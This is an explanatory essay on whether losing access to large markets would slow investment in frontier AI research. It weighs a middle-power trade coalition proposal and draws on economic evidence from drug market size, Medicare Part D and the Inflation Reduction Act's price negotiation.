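# Does losing access to large markets slow investment in frontier AI research?

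## The claim that a smaller market means less frontier AI research

Frontier AI research is building AI models more capable than existing ones. A small number of companies, chiefly in the United States and China, do most of it. They spend heavily on researchers, experiments and compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs models. The money comes from customers, and from investors who expect more customers later. Market access is the legal and practical ability to sell to buyers in a country or bloc. A government can remove it by banning imports, as can an exporter's own government by banning exports, which the US government did to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days in June 2026.

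The demand-side theory is that lower expected sales of AI reduce investment in advancing it. The theory appeals to people who want AI to advance more slowly because it gives a role to countries with no frontier developers of their own, which can refuse to buy AI even though they cannot halt a training run in California. Most of the evidence on how much, if at all, such a refusal would slow research comes from other products, such as medicines and manufactured exports.

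### From a closed market to slower progress

The theory has four steps. Losing access to a market reduces the revenue a developer can expect over the selling life of its models, which is what "market size" means here. The developer then has less cash of its own, and investors and lenders offer it less. It therefore spends less on frontier research, and models improve more slowly. The effect can shrink at each step, and these reductions multiply. If each step passed on 80 percent of the shock, only about 41 percent would remain after the fourth.

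A developer's revenue may not fall much when it loses access to a market, because it can find other buyers. Diversion, the part of the lost revenue that a firm recovers from other buyers or places, could be large for AI because the chips that served one country's customers can often soon serve another's. A developer that was already turning customers away for lack of capacity would lose very little, at least until supply caught up with demand. Customers in the closed country may also keep buying through a subsidiary or a reseller abroad.

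Funding may hold up even if revenue falls. A common objection to boycotts of AI companies is that a company that needs another billion dollars can raise it by selling shares, so a customer's $20 a month only changes how much of the company the existing owners give up. The reply is that investors buy the shares because they expect people to pay for the product. Which argument holds depends mostly on how many customers leave. *Using older AI models as a form of boycott*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers sticking to old ChatGPT models so as not to provide demand for new ones. No investor would notice one user doing this, but losing a whole bloc of buyers would change the forecasts investors rely on.

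There is some direct testimony that expected revenue limits spending at a frontier developer. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he did not buy more compute if he thought very capable AI was close. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve, so the company has to order based on revenue it does not yet have. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was tracking around $10 billion for 2026, and two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei said that if he ordered on that forecast and revenue came in at $800 billion, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. By the same arithmetic, fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to $250 billion.

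So a developer that saw a large market closing would have good reason to order less compute. But compute also serves customers, and a company expecting fewer of them could make much of the cut there and leave its research alone. If the closure were announced today, the developer would already have a year or two of capacity on order. It might then have to cut research sharply to pay its bills, or it might have spare chips to give its researchers.

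Even if losing a market reduces spending, progress may not slow much. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, makes a similar point about a US ban on new data centres in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. The ban would constrain only one input, so companies could still improve their algorithms or work offshore, and developers in China would carry on. A fall in revenue has the same weakness. It may also affect only some developers, in which case the frontier slows only until the others catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up.

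### A coalition of middle powers

The proposal closest to turning the theory into policy is a draft agreement for "middle powers", countries with sizeable economies that are not in the race between the United States and China. Leicht, a critic of the agreement, attributes it in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. The agreement aims to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and does not assume that either superpower will cooperate at the start.

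Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and impose comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software. The authors cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for these trade measures. If a country outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would escalate together from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The authors chose that threshold because they consider it high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but still reachable without one joining.

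The import limits are mainly meant to help a coalition press other states to join a system of verified limits on AI development, by making membership attractive and staying out costly, rather than to cut developers' research funding. One author, answering a critic online, did add that the harsher economic measures could slow the superpowers' AI programmes and buy time for middle powers to build up military deterrence. But he was referring to embargoes and isolation, which would do far more damage than a refusal to buy chatbots, and he offered this as a hope for the darker scenarios.

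If import limits work by putting pressure on governments, the relevant evidence is how governments respond to sanctions. But if the limits work by reducing companies' budgets, what matters is how companies respond to lost sales, whatever their governments decide.

The authors expect diplomatic and economic pressure to suffice only if the coalition forms early. They write that even complete economic isolation may not deter a superpower once it believes that superintelligence is within reach and is willing to bear enormous temporary costs for a chance at total victory. This also weakens the case for the budget route, because such a government would presumably pay for the research itself, and the developers' lost sales would then matter much less.

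Leicht doubts that the coalition would hold, because each member would gain a lot by defecting. He also thinks that rules which use a consumer market to influence foreign developers work best the first time, before anyone is watching. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly warns that countries that are indispensable consumers of AI services may be able to use that leverage only once before providers diversify away from them. A threat to close a market gives developers a reason to line up other buyers, so diversion may be higher by the time the market closes.

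Limits on supply restrict frontier AI research directly, whereas under the demand-side theory, research falls after sales are cut. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a US-Chinese coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), require approval for runs above 10^22, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research. Companies could still sell today's models.

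### Opponents of trade limits share the premise

People who want American AI companies to sell more abroad also argue that sales fund research. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), which calls for promoting US AI exports to the Global South, argues that companies would earn revenue there and "funnel those earnings back into domestic R&D", which would help them stay ahead in frontier models. Ron Wright, co-founder of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a business coalition, used the same argument to oppose broad limits on chip exports. In *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, he wrote that cutting companies off from large markets "shrinks the capital base that sustains U.S. innovation".

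This is weaker evidence than an admission from the other side, because Wright speaks for companies that want to sell and gives no figure for how much a lost market reduces research. More importantly, he and the Carnegie Endowment are worried about who does the research. Wright complains that when US firms are shut out, "competitors do not pause; they fill the gap". The Carnegie Endowment expects revenue from the markets that China wins to flow back to Chinese firms and help them grow. If they are right, closing a market to American developers moves some research to China, and the world total may fall by little or not at all.

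The answer depends largely on whether a study measures the amount of research, its direction or its location. The amount is the total that all developers do, the direction is what they work on, and the location is where they do it. Suppose a bloc stops buying AI models and a developer with 100 researchers responds. If it dismisses 20 of them and nobody else hires them for similar work, the amount of research falls. If it moves 20 of them from consumer products to military software, the direction changes but the amount does not. If it moves 20 of them to an office in another country, only the location changes, although statistics for the first country would show a fall of a fifth in research there.

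*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes a general slowdown in AI progress caused by a decline in overall funding from a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other work. Such a shift may help someone who wants to slow frontier research if the work moves away from more capable models, but not if it only moves to another way of building them. Relocating the research does little to slow it unless the new place has a smaller supply of staff, chips or power.

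Closing a market can even increase research inside it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others use binding public procurement to give suppliers outside the two superpowers anchor customers and "financeable revenue". Most buyers who give up American models will want a replacement, and their spending on it supports someone's research, though that research may not be near the frontier.

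### Putting a size on the effect

Grace also complained of a habit of treating any nonzero economic force as unlimited, when real-world outcomes often depend on finite quantities. The same caution applies to both camps here, since sales surely have some effect on research and the dispute is about how much.

Economists express the size of this effect as the elasticity of innovation, which is the percentage change in research, or in new products, that follows a one percent change in market size. If a toolmaker's expected sales fall by 10 percent and it then cuts research by 5 percent, the elasticity is about 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, research falls in proportion to the market. The elasticity could exceed 1 if firms had to pay rent and debt before funding research, so that research fell by a larger percentage than revenue. It would be near 0 if investors made up every shortfall.

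For a closed market, three quantities combine. Let s be the share of expected revenue that the developer loses, r the part of that loss that it recovers by diversion, and e the elasticity. The developer keeps 1 − s of its revenue and wins back s × r, which leaves 1 − s(1 − r) of what it had expected. If the elasticity is the same for small and large changes, then:

research after / research before = (1 − s(1 − r))^e

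A developer that loses 20 percent of its expected revenue and recovers half of it keeps 90 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, its research falls to the square root of 0.9, or about 95 percent of the earlier level. Other invented values show how far the answer moves:

| Share of revenue lost (s) | Part recovered (r) | Fall in research, e = 0.5 | Fall in research, e = 1 | Fall in research, e = 2 |
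|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 20% | half | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | none | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | half | 13% | 25% | 44% |

If a coalition with 20 percent of world GDP also supplied 20 percent of a developer's expected revenue, the first two rows would describe the middle-power agreement on the day it took effect. This assumption is loose because AI spending need not follow GDP.

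The formula is crude. It assumes a constant elasticity, but a value that fits a 5 percent dip in sales may be badly off for the loss of half a market. It also ignores timing, so it gives the same result for a cut next month as for one in three years. Because s refers to revenue over a product's whole selling life, a ban that everyone expects to end in a few weeks barely changes the result. The formula covers research at only one developer, so revenue that passes to a rival counts as a loss even if the rival spends all of it on research.

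The elasticity is harder to estimate than to use, because other things usually change at the same time as the market. Many studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. For example, if a country closes its market to foreign software, firms that sold a lot there might cut their research budgets from 100 to 90, while similar firms that never sold there raise theirs from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed firms would put the loss at 10, but difference-in-differences would put it at 20, assuming the exposed firms would also have reached 110 had the market stayed open.

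That assumption can fail because the two groups were already on different paths, or because the closure affects the comparison group. Suppose that without the closure both groups would have reached 105, and that the unexposed firms reached 110 only by hiring researchers whom the exposed firms had let go. Combined spending is then 200 instead of 210, so the real loss is 10, half the method's estimate. The exposed firms ended up 15 below where they would have been, but 5 of that moved to the unexposed firms. The method counts that 5 twice, as a loss to the exposed firms and as growth in the comparison group.

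## Drug research and the size of the market

Medicines are the best-studied case of how market size affects research, partly because commercial databases record what each drug earns and regulators list the drugs they approve. The research also costs so much that a company has to consider sales before it starts. According to *Is the price right?* (2024), developing a drug often takes more than a decade and costs billions of dollars, and on average fewer than 10 percent of candidates get through clinical trials (tests in people) and win approval.

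It is hard to tell how much larger markets increase drug innovation, because a good new drug creates its own market. Sales and innovation would rise together even if companies ignored sales when they chose what to work on. Economists therefore look for changes in demand that scientific progress did not cause. One is population ageing, which moves spending towards the diseases of older people whatever laboratories discover. Another is the extension of government insurance to people who used to pay for their own drugs or go without.

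### Ageing and new drugs in the United States

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, followed the American baby boomers through middle age. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories, such as antibiotics and contraceptives, and used a household survey from 1996–98 to work out what share of income people of each age spent on each category. They then held those shares fixed and applied them to the income of each age group in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

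potential market for a category = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × income of the age group)

Suppose people under 30 spend 0.1 percent of their income on a category of drugs and everyone else spends 0.3 percent. If the income of the young falls from $500 billion to $400 billion while that of older people rises from $500 billion to $600 billion, the potential market grows from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, even though total income is unchanged and there are no new drugs. Because the spending shares stay fixed, a successful new drug can raise the potential market only by keeping its users alive longer, and a separate check suggested that this made little difference.

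Acemoglu and Linn compared these potential markets with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each category. A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 6 percent more new drugs. Many of those were generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. For non-generic drugs the increase was about 4 percent, and for drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market it was 4 to 6 percent. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients seemed to respond most to how large the market would be five years later, as one would expect if companies plan ahead.

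The result held up with controls for public research funding and for the years of life lost to each disease. But giving every category equal weight lowered the estimate for non-generics to 1.8 and made it statistically insignificant, and leaving out antibiotics had much the same effect. The study also found no significant link between the size of the US market and patents, which companies usually apply for five to ten years before a drug is approved.

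An elasticity of 4 is larger than Acemoglu and Linn's own theory predicts. In their model, the best drug takes the whole market until a better one replaces it, and companies keep adding research until it no longer pays, so research should grow roughly in proportion to sales. They suggest that the estimate is higher because it measures the response to growth in the potential market rather than in actual sales. In a survey of doctors, actual use of a drug category rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in its potential market. Dividing the elasticity of 4 by this figure gives an elasticity of about 1 with respect to the actual market.

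This conversion is uncertain, because the second 4 has a wide margin of error and some of the extra use may have been a result of the new drugs rather than a cause of them. But a calculation in dollars supports it. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a potential market 2.5 percent larger would bring one more non-generic drug into the average category in each five-year period. That growth would be worth about $1.5 billion over the 15-year life of a typical drug, and their estimate implies three more drugs over those 15 years. Each would have only about $500 million, less than the roughly $800 million it costs to develop one. If actual spending grew four times as fast as potential spending, each drug would have about $2 billion, which is much more plausible.

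### A lower estimate from worldwide revenue

In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) compared expected revenue with the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient. They found an elasticity of only 0.23, so 10% more expected revenue went with about 2.3% more new drugs.

In a 2014 version of their paper, Dubois and colleagues estimated what each drug would earn over about 20 years, discounting later revenue by 5 percent a year. They used sales figures from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007 and filled in the missing years from the typical rise and fall of sales in each class of drug. Because successful drugs can themselves increase the size of the market, they relied on the part of revenue that could be predicted from population, national income and deaths from each disease.

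Dubois and colleagues also estimate that it takes, on average, about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to bring about one more new chemical entity. To get this figure, they divide the average revenue per drug by the elasticity. For example, if the average drug in some class earned $600 million over its life and the elasticity were 0.25, one more drug would take $2.4 billion of additional revenue. They consider their estimate plausible because a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop and about half of its revenue goes on costs such as manufacture and distribution.

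The estimate depends a good deal on the method. In the 2014 version, different specifications gave values between 0.03 and 0.32. The preferred specification with a single elasticity for all diseases gave 0.10, and the average rose to 0.23 when each class of drug had its own elasticity.

Competition is one obvious reason for research to grow more slowly than the number of patients. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the number of drugs is

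N = √(mt / 2K)

Here m is the number of potential patients, t is how much a patient loses by taking a drug that suits them less well, and K is the cost of developing a drug. Doubling the number of patients raises the number of drugs by only 41 percent, because more drugs push prices down. But revenue also grows by 41 percent, so the elasticity of the number of drugs with respect to revenue is still 1. In this model, the elasticity falls below 1 only if development costs rise as the market grows, perhaps because companies have already found the easier drugs.

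### Insurance and vaccines

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. In 2003, Congress passed a law adding subsidised cover for outpatient prescription drugs, known as Part D, which began in 2006. *Market size and innovation* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2013) uses this change to compare drug classes that Medicare patients buy often with classes they rarely buy.

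Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation* (2017) quotes their main results. The number of drugs entering Phase I trials, the first stage of testing in people, was 27 percent above the expected trend in 2004–05 and just over 50 percent above it by 2008–10. Drug approvals began to respond in 2008, with an elasticity of about 2.8.

Five years from a new law to new approvals is very fast for an industry that often needs more than ten to develop a drug. An earlier version, *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008), suggests that companies already had drug candidates that the new money made worth testing. Six cholesterol drugs entered Phase III trials, the last stage before approval, in 2007, compared with two or three in earlier years. Only one of the six was a new compound, and most of the others were combinations of drugs already on sale.

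Other work on Part D also suggests that the response was strongest close to the market. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, 2014) found that biotechnology companies developed more products for the illnesses of the elderly, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. *Market Size and Research* examined an earlier stage, biomedical research, and found no causal effect in the decade after Part D began. Scientists who publish basic research may have little reason to follow the sales of a drug that does not exist yet.

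Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) is about vaccines against six diseases. As Acemoglu and Linn describe it, she used three US policy changes that made some of these vaccines more profitable: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccination, and a 1986 fund that insured manufacturers against lawsuits. Companies started significantly more clinical trials for the affected diseases. Dubois and colleagues put her elasticity at 2.75 but decline to compare it directly with their own because vaccines and drugs have different development and approval costs.

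Unlike ageing, policy changes like these can be misleading evidence, because a government may choose to pay for treatments that are already improving quickly. Research on those treatments would have grown anyway.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Study | What changed | What the authors counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential US market | All new drugs, including generics | about 6 |
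| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential US market | Non-generic drugs | about 4 |
| Acemoglu and Linn, converted | Actual US market | Non-generic drugs | about 1 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare Part D | Approvals | about 2.8 |
| Finkelstein | US vaccine policies | Vaccines | 2.75 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Lifetime revenue in 14 countries | New chemical entities | 0.23 |

The highest figure is about 26 times the lowest, though much of that gap comes from definitions. Leaving out generics lowers the figure from 6 to 4, and using the actual market instead of the potential market lowers it from 4 to about 1. The two studies that counted new drugs over long periods still differ by a factor of four. A stricter definition of innovation does not explain this difference, because Acemoglu and Linn got similar results for drugs with new active ingredients. The later study may cover a period when new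 drugs had become harder to find. Dubois and colleagues say it is hard to know how the differences in method affect the results.

The choice of outcome matters more when a study counts trials. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) defines the elasticity in terms of either approvals or the start of Phase 1, 2 or 3 trials, but these need not change at the same rate. Companies may test weaker candidates when the market is larger, so that trials increase by more than successful drugs do.

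The estimated effect of market size also depends somewhat on which countries are included. The United States is only about 40 percent of the world drug market, and companies sell the same drug in many countries. When Acemoglu and Linn used a measure based on population alone, their elasticity for non-generics was 5.35 for the United States and 3.27 once they added Western Europe and Japan. Buyers' ability to pay also matters. Kyle and McGahan (2009), in an abstract that Healthcare Economist quotes, found that drug research increased when rich countries adopted patent protection but not when developing countries did. Sales in developing countries were probably too small for patents there to change companies' plans.

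A study of drug approvals a few years after a change in market size will mostly capture candidates that companies had already developed, as with the cholesterol drugs. New research programmes take much longer to lead to approvals.

### Research that moves between diseases

This evidence does not show whether a larger market increases total research or only moves it from one disease to another. The difference matters most when a market closes. When a country stops buying from the whole drug industry, the market for every type of drug shrinks at once, so companies cannot make up the loss by moving scientists to a different disease. Estimating the effect then requires knowing how much total research changes with market size, and the same is true for AI developers.

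Most of these studies cannot measure whether a larger total market increases research overall. They include "time effects", which remove any change common to all categories in a given period. This sensibly accounts for changes such as a faster regulator or a good decade for the whole industry, but it also removes any general increase in research from a larger market, leaving only a comparison between categories.

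Suppose an industry has 100 research teams, split evenly between heart disease and skin disease, and each market is worth $10 billion. The heart market then grows to $11 billion. There are no more scientists to hire, so companies divide the same 100 teams in proportion to the two markets, which puts about 52.4 on heart disease and 47.6 on skin disease. Heart research and the heart market have both grown by 10 percent relative to skin disease, so a comparison between the categories gives an elasticity of 1. But the elasticity for the whole industry is 0, because the total market has grown by 5 percent while total research has not grown.

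If companies had added one team, they would have had about 52.9 teams on heart disease and 48.1 on skin disease. The elasticity for the industry would then be 0.2, but the comparison between categories would still give 1, because it uses only the ratio between the two categories.

Acemoglu and Linn warn about this in a footnote. When they removed the time effects, their elasticity for non-generics fell from about 4 to 0.22, and for drugs with new active ingredients it fell to 0.41. These lower figures don't isolate the effect of market size on total research either, because they also reflect everything else that changed between 1970 and 2000. The 0.22 is not comparable to the 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues found, because they included time effects. Their figure therefore also compares classes of drugs, and the effect on total research could be even smaller.

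Part D gives some direct evidence that research shifted from some drugs to others. In the 2008 version of their study, Blume-Kohout and Sood estimated that trials rose 40 percent above trend in a class with the average share of Medicare patients. But the total number of drugs entering trials did not rise significantly above trend, and Phase III trials fell below trend in classes where Medicare patients filled 20 percent or less of prescriptions. The authors suspect that some of the new work for the elderly replaced work on drugs for younger people, although they cannot rule out that total research would otherwise have fallen. Real research spending at the 108 companies they followed barely grew between 2003 and 2005.

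Comparing drugs with other industries avoids the problem of shifts between diseases. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* (2026) makes this comparison for the years around the 2003 law. It shows no reliable difference between drug innovation and other innovation between 2002 and 2005. Drug innovation gained on the rest between 2004 and 2007, but the estimates for later periods are too imprecise to use, probably because of the financial crisis. So Part D may well have added some research, but probably much less than an elasticity of 2.8 would suggest.

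### When a market shrinks

Most of this evidence comes from markets that grew. The main exception is drugs for the young, whose potential market shrank as the baby boomers aged. Acemoglu and Linn found that fewer new drugs arrived in those categories. However, they estimated a single elasticity for growing and shrinking categories, so they did not test whether companies respond as strongly to shrinking markets as to growing ones. The decline was also slow and foreseeable decades ahead, so companies could respond just by starting fewer projects.

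When companies suddenly lose a market, they are in the middle of projects and have already spent money they cannot recover. Suppose a company has spent $600 million on a drug, needs another $200 million to finish it, and expects to earn $1 billion after production costs. If a large country then closes its market and expected earnings fall to $500 million, the company will still finish the drug, because it can spend $200 million to earn $500 million. A company that has not yet started would have to spend $800 million to earn the same $500 million, so it will not begin. Dubois and colleagues make the same point about governments that cut drug prices. The effect on innovation may be small at first because companies have already spent the money, but the lower price still discourages new projects.

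Drug approvals could therefore stay steady for years after a market shrinks, even as companies start fewer new programmes. Market growth can have a faster effect, because a company that already has drug candidates in reserve can begin a trial almost at once. So an elasticity that economists measure a few years after an expansion may overstate the response in the first years after a contraction, even if the long-run effects are equal.

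Companies may still cut projects they have already spent money on. Phase III trials are the most expensive stage, so a company can still face large costs late in development. During the political uncertainty of 2003, before Part D passed, companies appear to have cut back these trials, mainly in drug classes with few Medicare patients. Lost sales also immediately reduce a company's cash. If borrowing or selling shares costs more than using its own money, the company may cut research it still expects to be profitable.

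Another problem is that Part D changed revenue by much less than losing a whole market would. Blume-Kohout and Sood estimate in their working paper that it raised revenue by about 14 percent for a drug class with the average share of Medicare patients. Price cuts are a more direct test of how drug research responds to a shrinking market, and the US government has since begun to negotiate the prices that Medicare pays.

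## Drug price controls in the United States and Europe

The US Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) became law in August 2022 and allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices, which the 2003 law behind Part D had forbidden. The IRA cut what companies could expect to earn from their best-selling drugs, and its known date makes their response easier to measure. European governments have held drug prices down for decades. The effect of their controls is harder to measure, but it bears on whether low prices reduce research or only move it.

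### Which drugs lose revenue

Medicare negotiates prices only for brand-name drugs that have no generic competitor and on which it spends heavily. According to KFF's *Key Facts About Medicare Drug Price Negotiation* (2026), officials can select a small-molecule drug (a fairly simple chemical, often a pill) 7 years after its approval, and a biologic (a drug made from living cells, usually injected) after 11. The lower price takes effect about two years later, so companies can charge ordinary prices for roughly 9 or 13 years. Drugs that treat only rare diseases are exempt, as are those on which Medicare spends less than about $200 million a year.

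The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and Medicare estimates that they save 22 percent on those drugs. It expects to save 44 percent on the 15 drugs whose prices change in 2027. Officials have chosen another 15 for 2028. Together, these 40 drugs made up 36 percent of Medicare's drug spending in 2024, before subtracting some rebates.

The law also makes companies pay Medicare a rebate if they raise a drug's price faster than inflation. The rebate matters less for future drugs, because a company can charge more at launch.

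Other parts of the law increase demand. The law capped what patients pay for Part D drugs at $2,000 a year and for insulin at $35 a month, made some vaccines free, and gave more people on low incomes the most generous subsidies. Patients who pay less fill more prescriptions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, first projected that negotiation, rebates and the new Part D benefit would together reduce deficits by $129 billion between 2022 and 2031. CBO now expects them to increase deficits, because negotiation and rebates have saved less than it expected and patients have used more drugs than it expected.

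CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign*, from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, puts the cost of the new benefit at $200–300 billion over those years, against an original estimate of $30 billion, and the savings from negotiation and rebates at roughly $100–200 billion. Drug companies gain sales from the extra prescriptions, though the difference between the cost and the savings doesn't measure their gain, since some of the cost comes from subsidies that replaced patients' premiums. The IRA may therefore have reduced the industry's total revenue very little, or not at all.

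### Five lost drugs or 135

In late 2021, the House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the law. CBO projected that it would lead to about five fewer new drugs by 2039. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, two economists at the University of Chicago, projected 135 fewer.

Philipson and Durie (2021) set out their method in a companion paper on antiviral drugs, *The Impact of HR 5376 on Antiviral Innovation and Patient Health*, for which the drug company Gilead provided funding and input. They averaged the elasticities of innovation from ten earlier studies to get 1.54. They expected the bill to reduce revenue by 15 percent, and multiplied this by 1.54 to estimate that research spending would fall by about 23 percent. They then assumed that the number of new drugs would fall in proportion.

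The average depends heavily on one study. Philipson and Durie enter Acemoglu and Linn's result as 5, which is a third of the sum of all ten values. Acemoglu and Linn's own conversion gives about 1 for the actual market, and using that figure would have lowered the average to 1.14. The median of the ten values is 1. The list also mixes studies of prices with studies of patient numbers, and some of the highest values come from studies that compare types of drug rather than measure total research.

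*CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams 2021) describes a model that follows drug candidates through the three phases of human trials, rather than starting from an elasticity. In the model, a company moves a candidate into the next phase if the expected return exceeds the expected cost. Lower prices reduce expected returns, so companies drop some candidates. The losses grow over time because a candidate dropped before Phase I cannot enter Phase III several years later. Managed Healthcare Executive's *CBO updates model for assessing policy changes on drug innovation* reports an illustration in which a policy that cut returns on the top drugs by 15 to 25 percent reduced the number of new drugs by 0.5 percent in the first decade and 8 percent in the third.

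CBO (2023) forecast that the law that Congress finally passed would result in 13 fewer new drugs out of 1,300 over 30 years, or 1 percent. It expected worldwide revenue from new drugs to fall by 1 to 3 percent, so the implied elasticity over the whole period is between about a third and 1. The elasticity would be higher for the later decades alone, because by then companies would have made all their decisions under the new prices.

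Most of the disagreement is about revenue. Multiplying a revenue loss by an elasticity, as Philipson and Durie do, gives these falls in research:

| Fall in revenue | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 15% | 23% |

Using the Chicago estimate of revenue loss instead of CBO's multiplies the result by 7.5, while using the highest elasticity instead of the lowest multiplies it by about 3.

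CBO expected a small loss for three reasons. Negotiated prices take effect only after a drug has been on sale for about a decade, they apply only to Medicare, and companies can set the launch prices of future drugs with the law in mind. *The Potentially Larger Than Predicted Impact of the IRA* (Philipson, Ling and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Chicago that Gilead also helped to fund, looked only at the 9-year limit for small molecules. It estimated that the limit would reduce expected Medicare revenue from these drugs by 13.9 percent and US revenue by 4.2 to 8 percent. With the same elasticity of 1.54, the 8 percent reduction gave 79 fewer small-molecule drugs over 20 years.

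Philipson and colleagues argue that the true loss could be larger because rivals of a negotiated drug would have to cut their prices too. They calculate that by 2029, drug classes that include a negotiated small molecule would account for 86 percent of Medicare's spending on small molecules. But that is the share of spending that negotiation might affect, and the price cuts on rival drugs could be slight. CBO expected those cuts to produce less than 5 percent of the savings from negotiation.

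They also pointed to companies that had blamed the law when they cancelled projects. They wrote that at least three cancellations in four months implied 162 lost drugs in 18 years. But most drug candidates fail anyway, so cancelling three projects does not mean losing three drugs, and companies that oppose the law have a reason to blame it for cancellations they would have made regardless. Companies were calmer with their shareholders. The industry's trade association told a court in 2023 that the law would drastically slow innovation, but an AstraZeneca executive told investors in 2024 that its impact would be "manageable".

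A more serious gap in CBO's model is that it counts only new drugs and ignores research on new uses for existing ones. *Is the revised Congressional Budget Office model of new drug development fit for purpose?*, from the British health economics research group OHE, makes this criticism. About 65 percent of cancer drugs have more than one approved use. If the law mainly discouraged research on new uses, CBO's forecast could be right about new drugs and still miss much of the effect.

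### What companies did next

The most direct evidence on research spending comes from two researchers at the Brookings Institution, with funding from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices. Frank and Graham (2025), in *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, used the accounts of large drug companies from 2017 to 2024. Nearly all of these companies sell drugs that Medicare may select, so there was no unaffected group. Instead, Frank and Graham used difference-in-differences to compare companies that earned a larger share of their revenue from Medicare in 2019 with those that earned a smaller share. In simplified form, they estimated:

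research intensity = company effect + time effect + b × (Medicare share in 2019, counted only after August 2022)

Research intensity, which is research spending divided by revenue, averaged about 20 percent. A negative b would mean that companies with more to lose from the law had cut back on research relative to the others. The estimate was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Each additional percentage point of revenue from Medicare was associated with a 0.098 percentage point increase in research intensity.

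Research intensity is an awkward measure here because it rises when revenue falls. If a company with $10 billion in revenue loses $1 billion of it and keeps spending $2 billion on research, its intensity rises from 20 to 22 percent. Frank and Graham therefore also looked at the logarithm of research spending, and found a statistically significant increase in spending of about 0.7 percent for each additional percentage point of revenue that came from Medicare. A company at the upper quartile of Medicare exposure got 28.4 percent of its revenue from Medicare, against 16.8 percent at the lower quartile, so the estimate implies that its research spending rose by about 8 percent more.

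Price cuts seem unlikely to have caused this increase. Frank and Graham suggest that companies may have expected the extra demand to make up for the lower prices, or that the law made new drugs more attractive relative to old ones. The increase could also be due to chance. The sample is small and the method gives large companies more weight, so a few good years at one or two of them could affect the result. The comparison would also miss a cut that every company made equally.

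It also leaves out small biotechnology companies, many of which depend on venture capital. CBO found that drug companies' share of venture capital had risen since the law passed, but the amount they received could still have fallen. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* quotes the economist Rena Conti, who told a Senate committee in 2024 that she had found little evidence of a meaningful decrease in venture investment in new drugs.

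The evidence from clinical trial counts is more mixed. So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and her co-authors tracked company-sponsored trials from 2015 to 2024. Kang told Health Affairs, which published the study in January 2026, that the number of new trials rose until 2021, fluctuated during the pandemic and then returned to roughly its earlier level. Companies with drugs in the negotiations started fewer trials, but other companies made up the difference.

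The negotiated prices had not yet taken effect, so a shortage of cash does not explain the decline. Kang thinks that selection removed companies' uncertainty about future revenue, and that companies plan trials using forecasts two or three years ahead. Another possible explanation is that companies were already winding down research on these drugs as their patents neared expiry, since Medicare selects old, successful drugs.

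*Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) reports the largest decline. For this study, staff at the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research organisation that drug companies fund, counted trials of approved drugs that began between July 2014 and June 2025. After the IRA passed, the average number of new industry-funded trials fell by 36.6 percent, from 144.2 to 91.5 a month.

Government-funded trials, which NPC expected the law not to affect, also fell, from 18.7 to 13.4 a month (28.3 percent). If industry trials had fallen at the same rate, companies would have started about 103 a month, which leaves a decline of about 12 a month unexplained. NPC prefers a method that extends the trend from before the law. By that method, the number of industry trials started each month dropped immediately by 11.9 and then by a further 1.4 every month, while government-funded trials showed no significant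 break.

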